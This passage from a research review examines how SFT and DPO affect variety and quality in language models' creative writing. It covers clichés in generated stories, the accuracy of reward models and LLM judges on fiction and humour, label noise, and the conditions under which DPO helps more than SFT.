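| Distance from human style | n/a | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spread of style across stories | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

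SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the loss of thematic unevenness. SFT also reduced the combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict from 79% to 37%, close to the human 41%. DPO then cut it to 22%, while slightly increasing the shares of fear and sadness. Reinforcement learning changed little on any measure.

The change from the base model to SFT is hard to interpret. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions were asked to finish it at a given length in the same style. The base model's sentences also averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors. This suggests that some of its text was run-on or incoherent, which could explain why its style varied so widely. The change from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret because the prompt and sampling settings stayed the same.

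The final model also wrote in much the same way whichever source it was continuing. The combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three sources in the human endings, but by 3.3 points in the final model's. The largest distance in style between sources fell from 0.61 to 0.01. The prompt asked for the same tone and style as the original, so this uniformity is partly a failure to follow the instruction.

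Li and colleagues found the same direction of change in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, though they compared only the base and final versions. On New Yorker stories, the combined share fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% in the final ones. All three final models were closer to the human level than their base models were, and much closer than the final Olmo model, whose share was 21%. The severe muting of emotion may therefore be specific to Olmo's training.

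### How much variety each stage removes

A model can also lose variety among its answers to a single prompt. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the style of five endings to the same opening. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) measured differences in meaning among 16 stories per Reddit prompt, using two lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) did much the same for poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table shows the remaining variety as a percentage of the base model's.

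| Model and task | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, story endings | 83% | about 40% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, stories | 51% | 42% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, stories | 44% | 38% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% |

Most of the loss comes from DPO in the first row and from SFT in the others. The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest, because the measures differ and a long opening may keep any model's endings similar in some respects.

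Karouzos and colleagues argue that how the loss of variety splits between SFT and DPO depends on the training data. The Think line's SFT answers came from only two teacher models. Across 15 tasks, that line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The Instruct line, trained on a broader mix of sources, lost 38% and then 23%. If SFT has already narrowed the output, DPO has less variety to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT model. For stories, the two lines differed only slightly.

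The outputs became less varied in meaning but not in vocabulary. On Reddit prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.79 for the final Instruct model. DPO can also increase variety, as it did for New Yorker captions.

### Lighthouse keepers in the training data

The repetition can extend to particular names and settings. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary published fiction.

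Olmo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search them for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the text used to train the base model. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno's evidence that the clichés come from preference data is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest when they cite it. Such stories made up a larger share of the DPO data, but the SFT data had nearly four times as many, 2,092 against 548. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain how often models use them. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories.

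The study also counted lighthouses only in the chosen answer of each preference pair. For DPO, it would be more useful to know how much more often they appear in chosen stories than in rejected ones. Another test would be to generate stories with Olmo's SFT and DPO versions and see at which stage lighthouses become common. The study didn't measure the quality of the stories.

### A preference for familiar text

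Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a more general cause, which is that people who rate answers tend to favour familiar text. They describe a rating as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\epsilon$ is noise. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model, whose probabilities indicate how typical a text is. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

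To estimate $\alpha$, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability per token tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.57 means that raters would prefer an answer 64% of the time if its tokens were typically 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's.

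The result is good evidence that general ratings favour typical text, although equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the more typical one may have been clearer. HelpSteer covers general requests, so the result doesn't show how strongly this preference affects judgements of fiction.

The theory shows how a small preference could become a large one. With this reward, the best possible model under the usual objective is

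$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. A joke that was twice as probable as an equally good one in the base model would then become about 100 times as probable as the other.

However, the estimate of $\alpha$ used probability per token, while this formula uses the probability of the whole text. If raters respond to the per-token figure, the extra term in the exponent must be divided by the number of tokens. For two jokes of 100 tokens, the exponent would be only 1.06, so the more typical joke would still be about twice as probable. The HelpSteer result is therefore evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

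DPO can also narrow output without any bias towards the familiar. In an example from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. The optimal model gives the majority's choice 99.99991% of the time because, as in Pan and colleagues' formula, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the difference.

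Training does not seem to erase the other answers a model could give. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered much of the lost variety by asking finished models for several answers with a probability for each. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.83 for single requests to 3.01 with this method. Asking for a list of jokes without probabilities already raised it to 2.93.

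### How predictable the sentences are

A story can also seem flat because each sentence is too easy to predict from the last. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured this predictability using 28 models and stories from The New Yorker and writing workshops. At each point in a story, a model wrote its own next sentence, and Sui compared the probabilities it assigned to that sentence and to the author's. The authors' sentences were less predictable, with an average negative log-probability per token two to four times as high.

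Part of this gap is built into the test, because a sentence sampled from a model will usually be probable under the same model. Sui therefore gives more weight to pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the preceding story $x$ raises the probability of a sentence $y$:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

The models' sentences depended more on the preceding text than the authors' did. Among models trained to follow instructions, this difference was larger for creative writing (2.15) than for essays (1.71) or news (1.73). The measure removes only part of the model's built-in advantage, which comes from having written its sentence to follow that text, but Sui also checked the design by using a separate model to do the scoring.

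The evidence that later training widens the gap is mixed. On New Yorker stories, the ratio of negative log-probabilities rose from 2.20 for the Olmo 3 7B base model to 3.30 for the Instruct version. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell slightly, from 2.17 to 2.13. On PMI, the gap widened in seven of the 11 model pairs and narrowed in three. Sui didn't test the versions after SFT and DPO separately, so we can't tell which stage caused these changes.

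Sui also tested whether less predictable text was better, using a reward model trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing. Less predictable text tended to score higher, but the average correlation was only 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' own, and even the latter accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rankings. Making a model less predictable would therefore not necessarily make its fiction much better.

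### Restoring variety with SFT

SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, used SFT to teach an instruction-tuned model when to write more like a base model. They first generated 12,000 answers to 4,000 writing prompts by switching between two models within each answer. The base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the instruction-tuned model supplied punctuation and the more predictable words. They then put special markers around the base model's passages and trained the instruction-tuned model on the marked text. The trained model inserts the markers itself when it writes a story, so it no longer needs the base model.

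The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Language models estimated the difference in plot structure and rated coherence and relevance out of 5. The last column gives scores out of 10 from a reward model for writing quality.

| Version | Distance in meaning | Difference in plot | Coherence | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
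| CrPO (weighted DPO) | 0.350 | 0.514 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| SFT on the same text, unmarked | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Most of the added variety came from the mixed text, since SFT without the markers added nearly as much. The markers did more for the writing-quality score. CreativeInstruct also produced more variety than CrPO, the weighted DPO method of Ismayilzada and colleagues, although they trained CrPO mainly on short creativity tasks.

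The gains came with some loss of quality, although Sahu and colleagues say there was none. In all five models they tested, CreativeInstruct scored lower than the instruction-tuned version on both coherence and relevance. Writing quality rose in four of the models but fell from 7.39 to 6.32 in Qwen3 32B.

Three students compared the CreativeInstruct and instruction-tuned versions of Llama on 50 topics, reading five very short stories from each. They rated CreativeInstruct's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons, a significant result, and more diverse in 57.4%, which was not significant. They also judged quality, but agreed less often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was −0.167), so the team excluded those judgements. The test therefore doesn't show whether the stories were better overall.

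### Narrower but better liked

A narrower range may be acceptable if each story is better, and Karouzos and colleagues provide the best evidence of such an improvement. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, stories by the final Think and Instruct models each beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO and with no reward for creative writing, kept almost all of the base model's variety, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

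However, the judge compared every version only with the base model, which is a weak baseline because it hasn't learned to respond to requests. It never compared DPO's stories directly with SFT's. A model judge may also favour familiar text. Karouzos and colleagues treat these results as supplementary for similar reasons.

Li and colleagues consider another defence, that training removes excess emotion and makes the style consistent, as a good editor would. They reply first that the final model was further from human levels of emotion than the base model. By their own figures, only the share of neutral sentences moved further from the human level, and only slightly. The shares of conflict and of surprise or curiosity moved closer.

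Their stronger reply is that New Yorker stories have been professionally edited, yet the final model's endings differed more from them than from the workshop or self-published stories. If training worked like good editing, one would expect the opposite. Still, one magazine's taste is a narrow standard for good fiction, and many readers might prefer the plainer version. Li and colleagues did not ask readers and make no claim about quality. Olmo's SFT and DPO versions are both public, so it would be fairly simple to test this directly by having readers compare single stories from each, and then sets of ten.

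## How well people, language models and reward models judge creative text

DPO learns from preference labels, so it can improve a model's jokes or stories only if the labels reflect what readers like. In most of the experiments on creative text, a language model or reward model labelled the preference pairs, judged the results, or both. Tests of such judges suggest that many are barely better than guessing, although training on human preferences can improve them considerably.

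### Judging texts without obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which cover eight genres, including fiction, poetry and humour but also CVs and product manuals. The team removed texts with obvious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. They aimed to match the texts in each pair for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so that they would differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

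The team tested standard reward models, which output a score directly, and reasoning reward models, which write out their reasoning first. They also had general language models choose the better text. The 64.6% average below is calculated from the published results.

| Kind of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | English fiction | English humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 33.9–62.9% | 52.2–64.9% |
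| Reasoning reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 57.4–89.6% | 54.4–72.9% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 40.8–71.0% | 40.5–58.5% |

The 81.8% that the paper's abstract gives for reasoning reward models is the English score of the best of three. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later reported only 44.7% for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons before judging. Reasoning didn't consistently help LLM judges either. The 81.8% therefore shows that one small model was unusually good at this test, but it doesn't show that reasoning generally makes models better at judging creative text.

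The paper also reports that the accuracy of standard reward models falls from 95% to 52.7% when objective differences are absent. But the 95% comes from RewardBench, a different test that covers safety, factual errors and following instructions. The study didn't score the same pairs with and without objective differences, so it can't show how much those differences matter. The 52.7% is also uncertain, because one of the four standard models was built for mathematics and its English scores match another model's in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error.

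The pairs are not well matched for length. In English, the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge could probably beat guessing by always choosing the longer text. Some of the large differences in score between genres are also based on very few pairs. The abstract's lowest and highest scores, 18.2% and 81.8%, both appear in the Chinese poetry results, where they probably represent two and nine correct answers out of 11.

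The chosen English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, so the annotators saw a clear difference that many models missed. Models can also struggle to compare human writing with model writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that reward models often prefer stories by language models to stories by people.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Developers often try to improve a judge by giving it written criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences such criteria can capture. They divide shared preferences into three parts:

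- The verifiable part is what a program can check, such as how a story uses paragraphs.
- The articulable part is what someone can describe for a language model to score, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
- The tacit part is what remains predictable from the text but escapes both programs and written criteria.

Noise and purely personal preferences make up the rest.

The team measured the parts by training three kinds of model to predict which texts people preferred. One used only the results of programs, another added scores on written criteria, and the full model learned directly from the texts and human preferences. The figures below are the chance that a model ranks a random preferred text above a random text that was not preferred, so guessing would score 0.5.

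| What the models predicted | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for Reddit stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Followers of serial fiction | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 66% |
| Upvotes for Reddit jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Selection for a list of the best very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | All |

The last column is the ratio of two improvements over guessing. For Reddit stories, it is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. Programs alone account for 37%, written criteria add 19%, and the other 43% is the tacit part. Taste in jokes was easier to put into words than taste in stories, which surprised the team. None of the models predicted the best-of list well, so the absence of a gap there doesn't mean that editors' taste is easy to describe.

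More criteria of the same kind probably wouldn't close the gap for stories. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the team estimates that it would level off at 0.668. A stronger model or a better rubric might raise the score further, because the strongest judge in the main tests on stories had 31 billion parameters and no professional writer drew up criteria for the study.

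The full model may also have learned features unrelated to quality. As Spangher and colleagues adjusted for more of these features, its score fell towards a projected 0.73. If the criteria still scored 0.665, they would account for 72% of the signal instead of 57%. The remaining gap between the model and the criteria may reflect differences between individual raters, which the researchers say they couldn't separate from shared taste that nobody can express.

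The gap still affected which stories the models chose. When the criteria-based model and the full model picked different human stories for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was 1.5 times as likely to be the full model's pick as the criteria-based model's. Among stories by language models, the criteria-based model tended to favour escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

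This matters for DPO because human votes can reflect preferences that nobody has written down. If a language model labels the pairs by following a rubric, much of that information may be lost, especially for stories. Spangher and colleagues did not test this by training a model to write.

### Training a model to rank captions

Training on a fairly small amount of human preference data can make a model a much better judge. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* used SFT to train GPT-4o to choose the funnier of two New Yorker captions, with 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons. SFT suits this task because the contest voters' ranking gives every pair a correct answer. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the voters on cartoons left out of training.

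| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after SFT | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five human experts | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

Better cartoon descriptions and explanations of the captions added a few points, but most of the gain came from the human preferences. Telling GPT-4o to judge as a New York lawyer, a literature student or Bob Mankoff, the best of the human experts, made little difference.

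The fine-tuned model matched the average expert at predicting this audience's votes, which is a narrower ability than an expert's sense of humour. The model had trained on thousands of the audience's choices, while the experts picked the caption they found funnier. The expert averages also come from only 50 pairs of each kind.

### Whether better judges lead to better writing

The caption team suggests using its model to select or improve new captions but leaves that to future work. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained an open model that reached 76.1% on a similar ranking test. Like the caption team, they measured how well their model understood captions without testing its writing.

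*StoryAlign* trained a reward model on human story preferences. In best-of-N sampling, this model generally chose better stories than other reward models did.

Using a judge to train a writing model is harder than using it to rank existing text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared judges fine-tuned on Reddit votes as a source of labels for online DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering ranked a fixed set of stories more accurately than those that answered directly, but the models trained with the direct judges scored higher. Those scores came from a model also trained on Reddit votes, so it isn't clear which stories people would have preferred. In *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026), training on an automatic reward for conversation improved the overall score, but humour improved by less than the target.

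Ranking tests may overstate how useful a judge will be in training. The tests often compare texts of very different quality, while several attempts by one model are likely to be closer in quality. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 63.2% when the captions were closer in quality. The model being trained can also start to produce texts unlike any the judge learned from, as probably happened with PPO on New Yorker captions.

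### How label noise weakens DPO

Suppose a reader has a clear favourite in each of 100 pairs of jokes, and the labels match the reader's taste 60% of the time. Sixty pairs push the model towards what the reader likes and 40 push it away, which leaves a net signal of 20 pairs. For $n$ pairs with label accuracy $a$, the net signal is

$$n(2a - 1).$$

At 82.4% accuracy, 100 pairs give a net signal of about 65. At 52.7%, they give about 5.

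If 60% of preference labels are correct, 100 pairs give on average 20 more correct labels than wrong ones, and chance typically changes that margin by about 10. With 10,000 pairs, the average margin is 2,000 and the typical variation is about 100. A large dataset can therefore compensate for random errors, which may be why noisy Reddit votes were still useful for DPO.

Noise also reduces the preference margin that DPO can learn. Suppose 80% of readers prefer joke A to joke B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are reversed at random, the share that favours A changes from $p$ to

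$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p),$$

and the margin becomes $\ln\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$. The last column below shows how much the difference in log-probability between A and B would grow at the lowest possible DPO loss, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Labels recorded correctly | Labels favouring A | Reward margin | Growth in log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.75 | 7.5 |
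| 60% | 56% | 0.24 | 2.4 |

With 60% accuracy, the model still learns to prefer A, but the margin is less than a fifth of what it would be without errors.

This calculation assumes many labels on the same or similar pairs, so that correct and incorrect ones partly cancel out. If each pair has only one label and the model trains long enough, it can memorise the incorrect labels too, so more epochs could make noisy data more harmful.

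Consistent errors are worse than random ones because more data doesn't remove them. If judges choose the funnier joke in 60 of 100 pairs and the longer joke in 70, the funnier joke wins 20 more pairs than it loses, while the longer joke wins 40 more. DPO may then make jokes longer more reliably than it makes them funnier.

### Random error and differing taste

Raters might disagree about which of two jokes is better because one of them is tired and picks the wrong joke by accident, but careful raters can also disagree because one likes puns and the other doesn't. Averaging many verdicts reduces the effect of accidental errors, but it also removes information about what individual readers like.

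Suppose half an audience rates a pun 9 out of 10 and an absurd joke 2, while the other half does the reverse. Everyone rates a mild observation 6. The pun and the absurd joke both average 5.5, so labels based on average ratings would favour the observation, even though everyone rated one of the jokes higher. Asking more people with the same split in taste would make that result more certain.

The caption experts seem to have shared some preferences that the voters didn't. On the harder pairs, two experts agreed with each other 67.7% of the time, but the average expert agreed with the voters only 61.6% of the time. If the experts had the same taste as the voters and only made independent mistakes, they should agree with each other less often than with the voters, because either expert could be mistaken. They would agree on about 53% of the pairs if all the pairs were equally hard. The sample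 is small, and the voters' ranking may contain some errors.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar divide in fiction. It modelled which features of a text predicted each reader's preferences, then grouped readers with similar patterns. Most general readers fell into one group and most critics and other experts into the other, although the grouping used no information about their backgrounds. Literature students were more evenly split. Because the readers came from five datasets, differences between the texts or rating tasks may explain some of the pattern.

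Audiences for jokes differ too. A model that Tikhonov and Ivanov trained on Reddit votes predicted 83% of Reddit preferences, but only 52% of paid raters' preferences and 51% of those collected on their own website. A model trained on the paid raters' preferences predicted 72% of Reddit preferences but only 64% of the paid raters' own. This suggests the paid raters were less consistent, so the differences in accuracy probably reflect noise as well as taste.

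Showing people the same pair of texts again later can help separate differences in taste from inconsistent judgement. If a reader keeps giving the same verdict while others disagree, the disagreement probably reflects taste. A developer could then train a model for a particular audience instead of averaging everyone's preferences. Most public datasets of votes don't allow this because they record totals rather than individual choices.

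### Using one judge for both training and evaluation

Evaluation is less reliable when the judge that chose the training data also measures the result. HumorGen used the same LLM for both in one of its main tests. That LLM gave puns low scores, so a model could score higher just by avoiding them, and some of the measured gain could come from that rather than from funnier jokes.

The same arrangement can also hide a gain from DPO. If SFT has already taught the model most of what the judge rewards, DPO may add little to its score. Readers might like better rhythm, but the score wouldn't reflect it if the judge ignored rhythm. HumorGen's human ratings can't show whether there was such a gain, because all three raters agreed little more often than chance would predict.

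Even an unbiased judge can hide an improvement if its verdicts are noisy. Suppose readers prefer the DPO model's joke to the SFT model's 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with readers 60% of the time. The measured win rate would be

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

A 60% win rate is two standard errors above chance after about 100 comparisons, but a 52% win rate needs about 2,500. An LLM judge could therefore report a tie where people would see a clear difference, if its win rate is closer to 50% than theirs.

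A second judge is a useful check only if its errors differ from the first judge's. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) offers some reassurance about one bias that judges might share, a preference for predictable stories. Training after the base-model stage made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased this preference when they acted as judges. Before using a judge, the team checked whether it preferred intact stories to shuffled ones. In a pilot, judges passed this check when asked which text was "better", but not when asked which was more "creative".

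Human verdicts that played no part in training provide a more direct check. If they show that a judge is right with probability $a$ and its errors are random, a developer can estimate the true win rate from the measured rate $m$ as

$$\frac{m - (1-a)}{2a - 1}.$$

With $m = 0.52$ and $a = 0.6$, this gives the original 60%. At this accuracy, the correction multiplies any error in the measured win rate by five, so it works much better with a more accurate judge. The human verdicts should cover texts by the models being compared, because the judge's accuracy may be different on other texts.

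## What separates the cases where DPO helps from those where it does not

DPO did better than SFT in five of the nine experiments on creative tasks that allow a comparison, and made little or no difference in the other four.

| Task | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Judge | DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about the news | Top 10 of 24 jokes by larger models | Top five against bottom five of the same jokes | LLM judges | No clear difference |
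| New Yorker captions, 2024 | Mostly ordinary contest entries | Entries with clearly different public ratings | GPT-4 models | Much better |
| New Yorker captions, 2026 | Top 10% of contest entries | The model's own captions, ranked by an automatic reward | Model of contest ratings | No clear difference |
| Japanese puns | Human puns | The same puns against the model's own attempts | Pun detectors and GPT-4o | Better |
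| Sonnets | Shakespeare | Shakespeare against the model's own attempts | Overlap with the original | Almost no difference |
| Essays in another student's style | Students' own essays | The model's own rewrites, ranked mainly by style | Style classifier | Better style |
| Reddit stories | Posted stories | Posted stories, ranked by votes | Model of Reddit votes | Better |
| Word lists for stories | Best of the model's 100 lists | Best list against worst | Reward model | No clear difference |
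| Creativity tasks | Highly rated human answers | Human answers with different ratings | People, indirectly | Much better |

For the word lists, DPO was an alternative to SFT, not a later stage of training. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove what makes DPO work, but it can rule out some simple explanations.

### How good the SFT examples were

Ajayi and Mitra attributed their null result on news jokes to the high quality of their SFT examples. The other three null results fit this explanation, since they also involved excellent examples or the best ones available. Two of the gains also fit it, because SFT for the 2024 captions and the Reddit stories used mostly ordinary texts.

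The other three gains are harder to explain this way. The pun and essay models were trained on exactly the kind of text they were supposed to write. On the creativity tasks, SFT used the highest-rated answers but still seems to have made the model worse. Whether DPO helps may therefore depend more on the weaknesses of the SFT model than on those of its training examples.

HumorGen allows a rough test of this idea. Ajayi and Mitra trained two SFT models on the same jokes, and the one that also learned to write out its reasoning did worse. They then ran DPO on both with the same settings. They tested the models on the 50 headlines and on 400 prompts of eight kinds, including odd facts, quotations and imaginary scenarios.

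| Test | Judge | SFT | DPO | SFT with reasoning | DPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts | Llama | 1128 | 1124 | 1085 | 1117 |
| 400 prompts | Qwen | 1132 | 1138 | 1106 | 1148 |
| 50 headlines | Llama | 1140 | 1135 | 1050 | 1031 |
| 50 headlines | Qwen | 1194 | 1203 | 1064 | 1132 |

DPO made no clear difference to the ordinary model in any test. It improved the reasoning model in three of the four, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. Those gains imply that the DPO version would beat its SFT version 54% to 60% of the time. In the fourth test, on 50 headlines with Llama as the judge, the reasoning model did worse after DPO, which seemed to be evidence against a ceiling.

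These results give the ceiling explanation more support than that one test suggested, but the ceiling can't simply be the quality of the jokes, because that was the same for both models. Room for improvement isn't enough for DPO to help either, since the ordinary model was still well behind Kimi-K2 and DPO didn't bring it any closer. DPO may be better at repairing a poor SFT stage than at improving a model that has already learned its examples well.

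### Whether the chosen answers were new

DPO can also help by introducing good answers that SFT didn't use. Pan and colleagues show that in one setting this is nearly all it does. They keep the chosen answers fixed and sample each rejected answer from the model as it trains. For each pair, DPO changes the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

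When $\beta$ is small, the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ stays close to one half. The term for the rejected answer averages to zero, because that answer comes from the model itself:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)=\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

What remains is the SFT update on the chosen answer, multiplied by $\beta/2$, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

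One test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through SFT. More SFT on the best available answers raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, while online DPO with the same chosen answers raised it to 37.6. With a smaller set of prompts, the scores were 18.7 for SFT and 19.0 for DPO. Most of DPO's apparent gain therefore came from the new answers.

If SFT has already used those answers, DPO of this kind should add little. The sonnet results fit that prediction, but DPO helped with puns even though the pun team also reused its SFT examples as chosen answers and the model's own attempts as rejected ones. One possible reason is that the team collected the rejected puns before DPO began. As the model changed, the rejected puns no longer represented what it would write, so their effect no longer averaged to zero. The team also used $\beta = 0.5$, which makes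 the approximation less accurate.

The creativity experiment also reused many of its SFT answers, and DPO still did much better than SFT. Reusing answers removes one possible source of improvement but doesn't prevent DPO from helping.

### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues disagree about which property of the pairs matters most, although both teams started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

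Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. With the worst answer always rejected, choosing a better answer as the preferred one raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. But this also widened the gap between the two answers, so they ran a more controlled test.

| Change to the pairs | Kept the same | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers | Size of the gap, approximately | 7.1 to 8.7 points |
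| Worse rejected answers | Chosen answers | 0.8 to 1.4 points |

Geng and colleagues built 21 preference datasets from the answers of seven Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose as the rating gap between preferred and rejected answers widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers made little further difference once they were about as good as the answers of the model being trained.

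DPO on pairs of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and a model half its size raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs raised it to 63.0, although their chosen answers came from much stronger models and the pairs cost about $10,000 to rate with GPT-4o.

The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain the disagreement. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairs from the two small models took Tülu to 36.1, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best answers. Geng and colleagues used several times as many prompts, which may have compensated for weaker answers. The poorer chosen answers in Pan and colleagues' tests may also have been below the student's own level, where both teams would expect quality to matter.

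A wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers didn't always help. Training on two of the 21 datasets, where the gap was narrow, made Tülu worse. Both used answers from the 72-billion-parameter model, paired in one dataset with answers from the 32-billion model and in the other with answers from the 14-billion model. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially damaging when even the rejected answer is much better than what the model being trained writes.

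The evidence from creative tasks is also mixed. A wider gap helped in Liu and May's style experiments, but adding the worst word lists as rejected answers barely changed quality.

### Where the answers came from

Whether the pairs include the model's own answers doesn't separate the successes from the failures in the table, though developers often prefer such pairs because they show the mistakes the model makes. Pairs written entirely by others worked for the 2024 captions, Reddit stories and creativity tasks, but not for the news jokes. Pairs written entirely by the model worked for the essays, but not for the 2026 captions or word lists. Mixed pairs worked for puns and did almost nothing for sonnets.

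Drawing a small share of the data from the model's own answers can still help. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% did not improve the score further.

It may also be better to use the model's own text for the chosen answer. For training on unsafe requests, *Index SLM Technical Report* compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when told to refuse. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. A comedian's jokes could cause similar problems if they are very unlike what the model writes. SFT on such jokes beforehand should reduce the problem, and may explain why human puns worked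 as chosen answers.

How the two answers in a preference pair differ probably matters more than who wrote them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions that Llama and Qwen models expressed during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed these opinions quickly, but DPO on a standard preference dataset then changed the share of any stance by at most 0.13 on the three topics with published figures.

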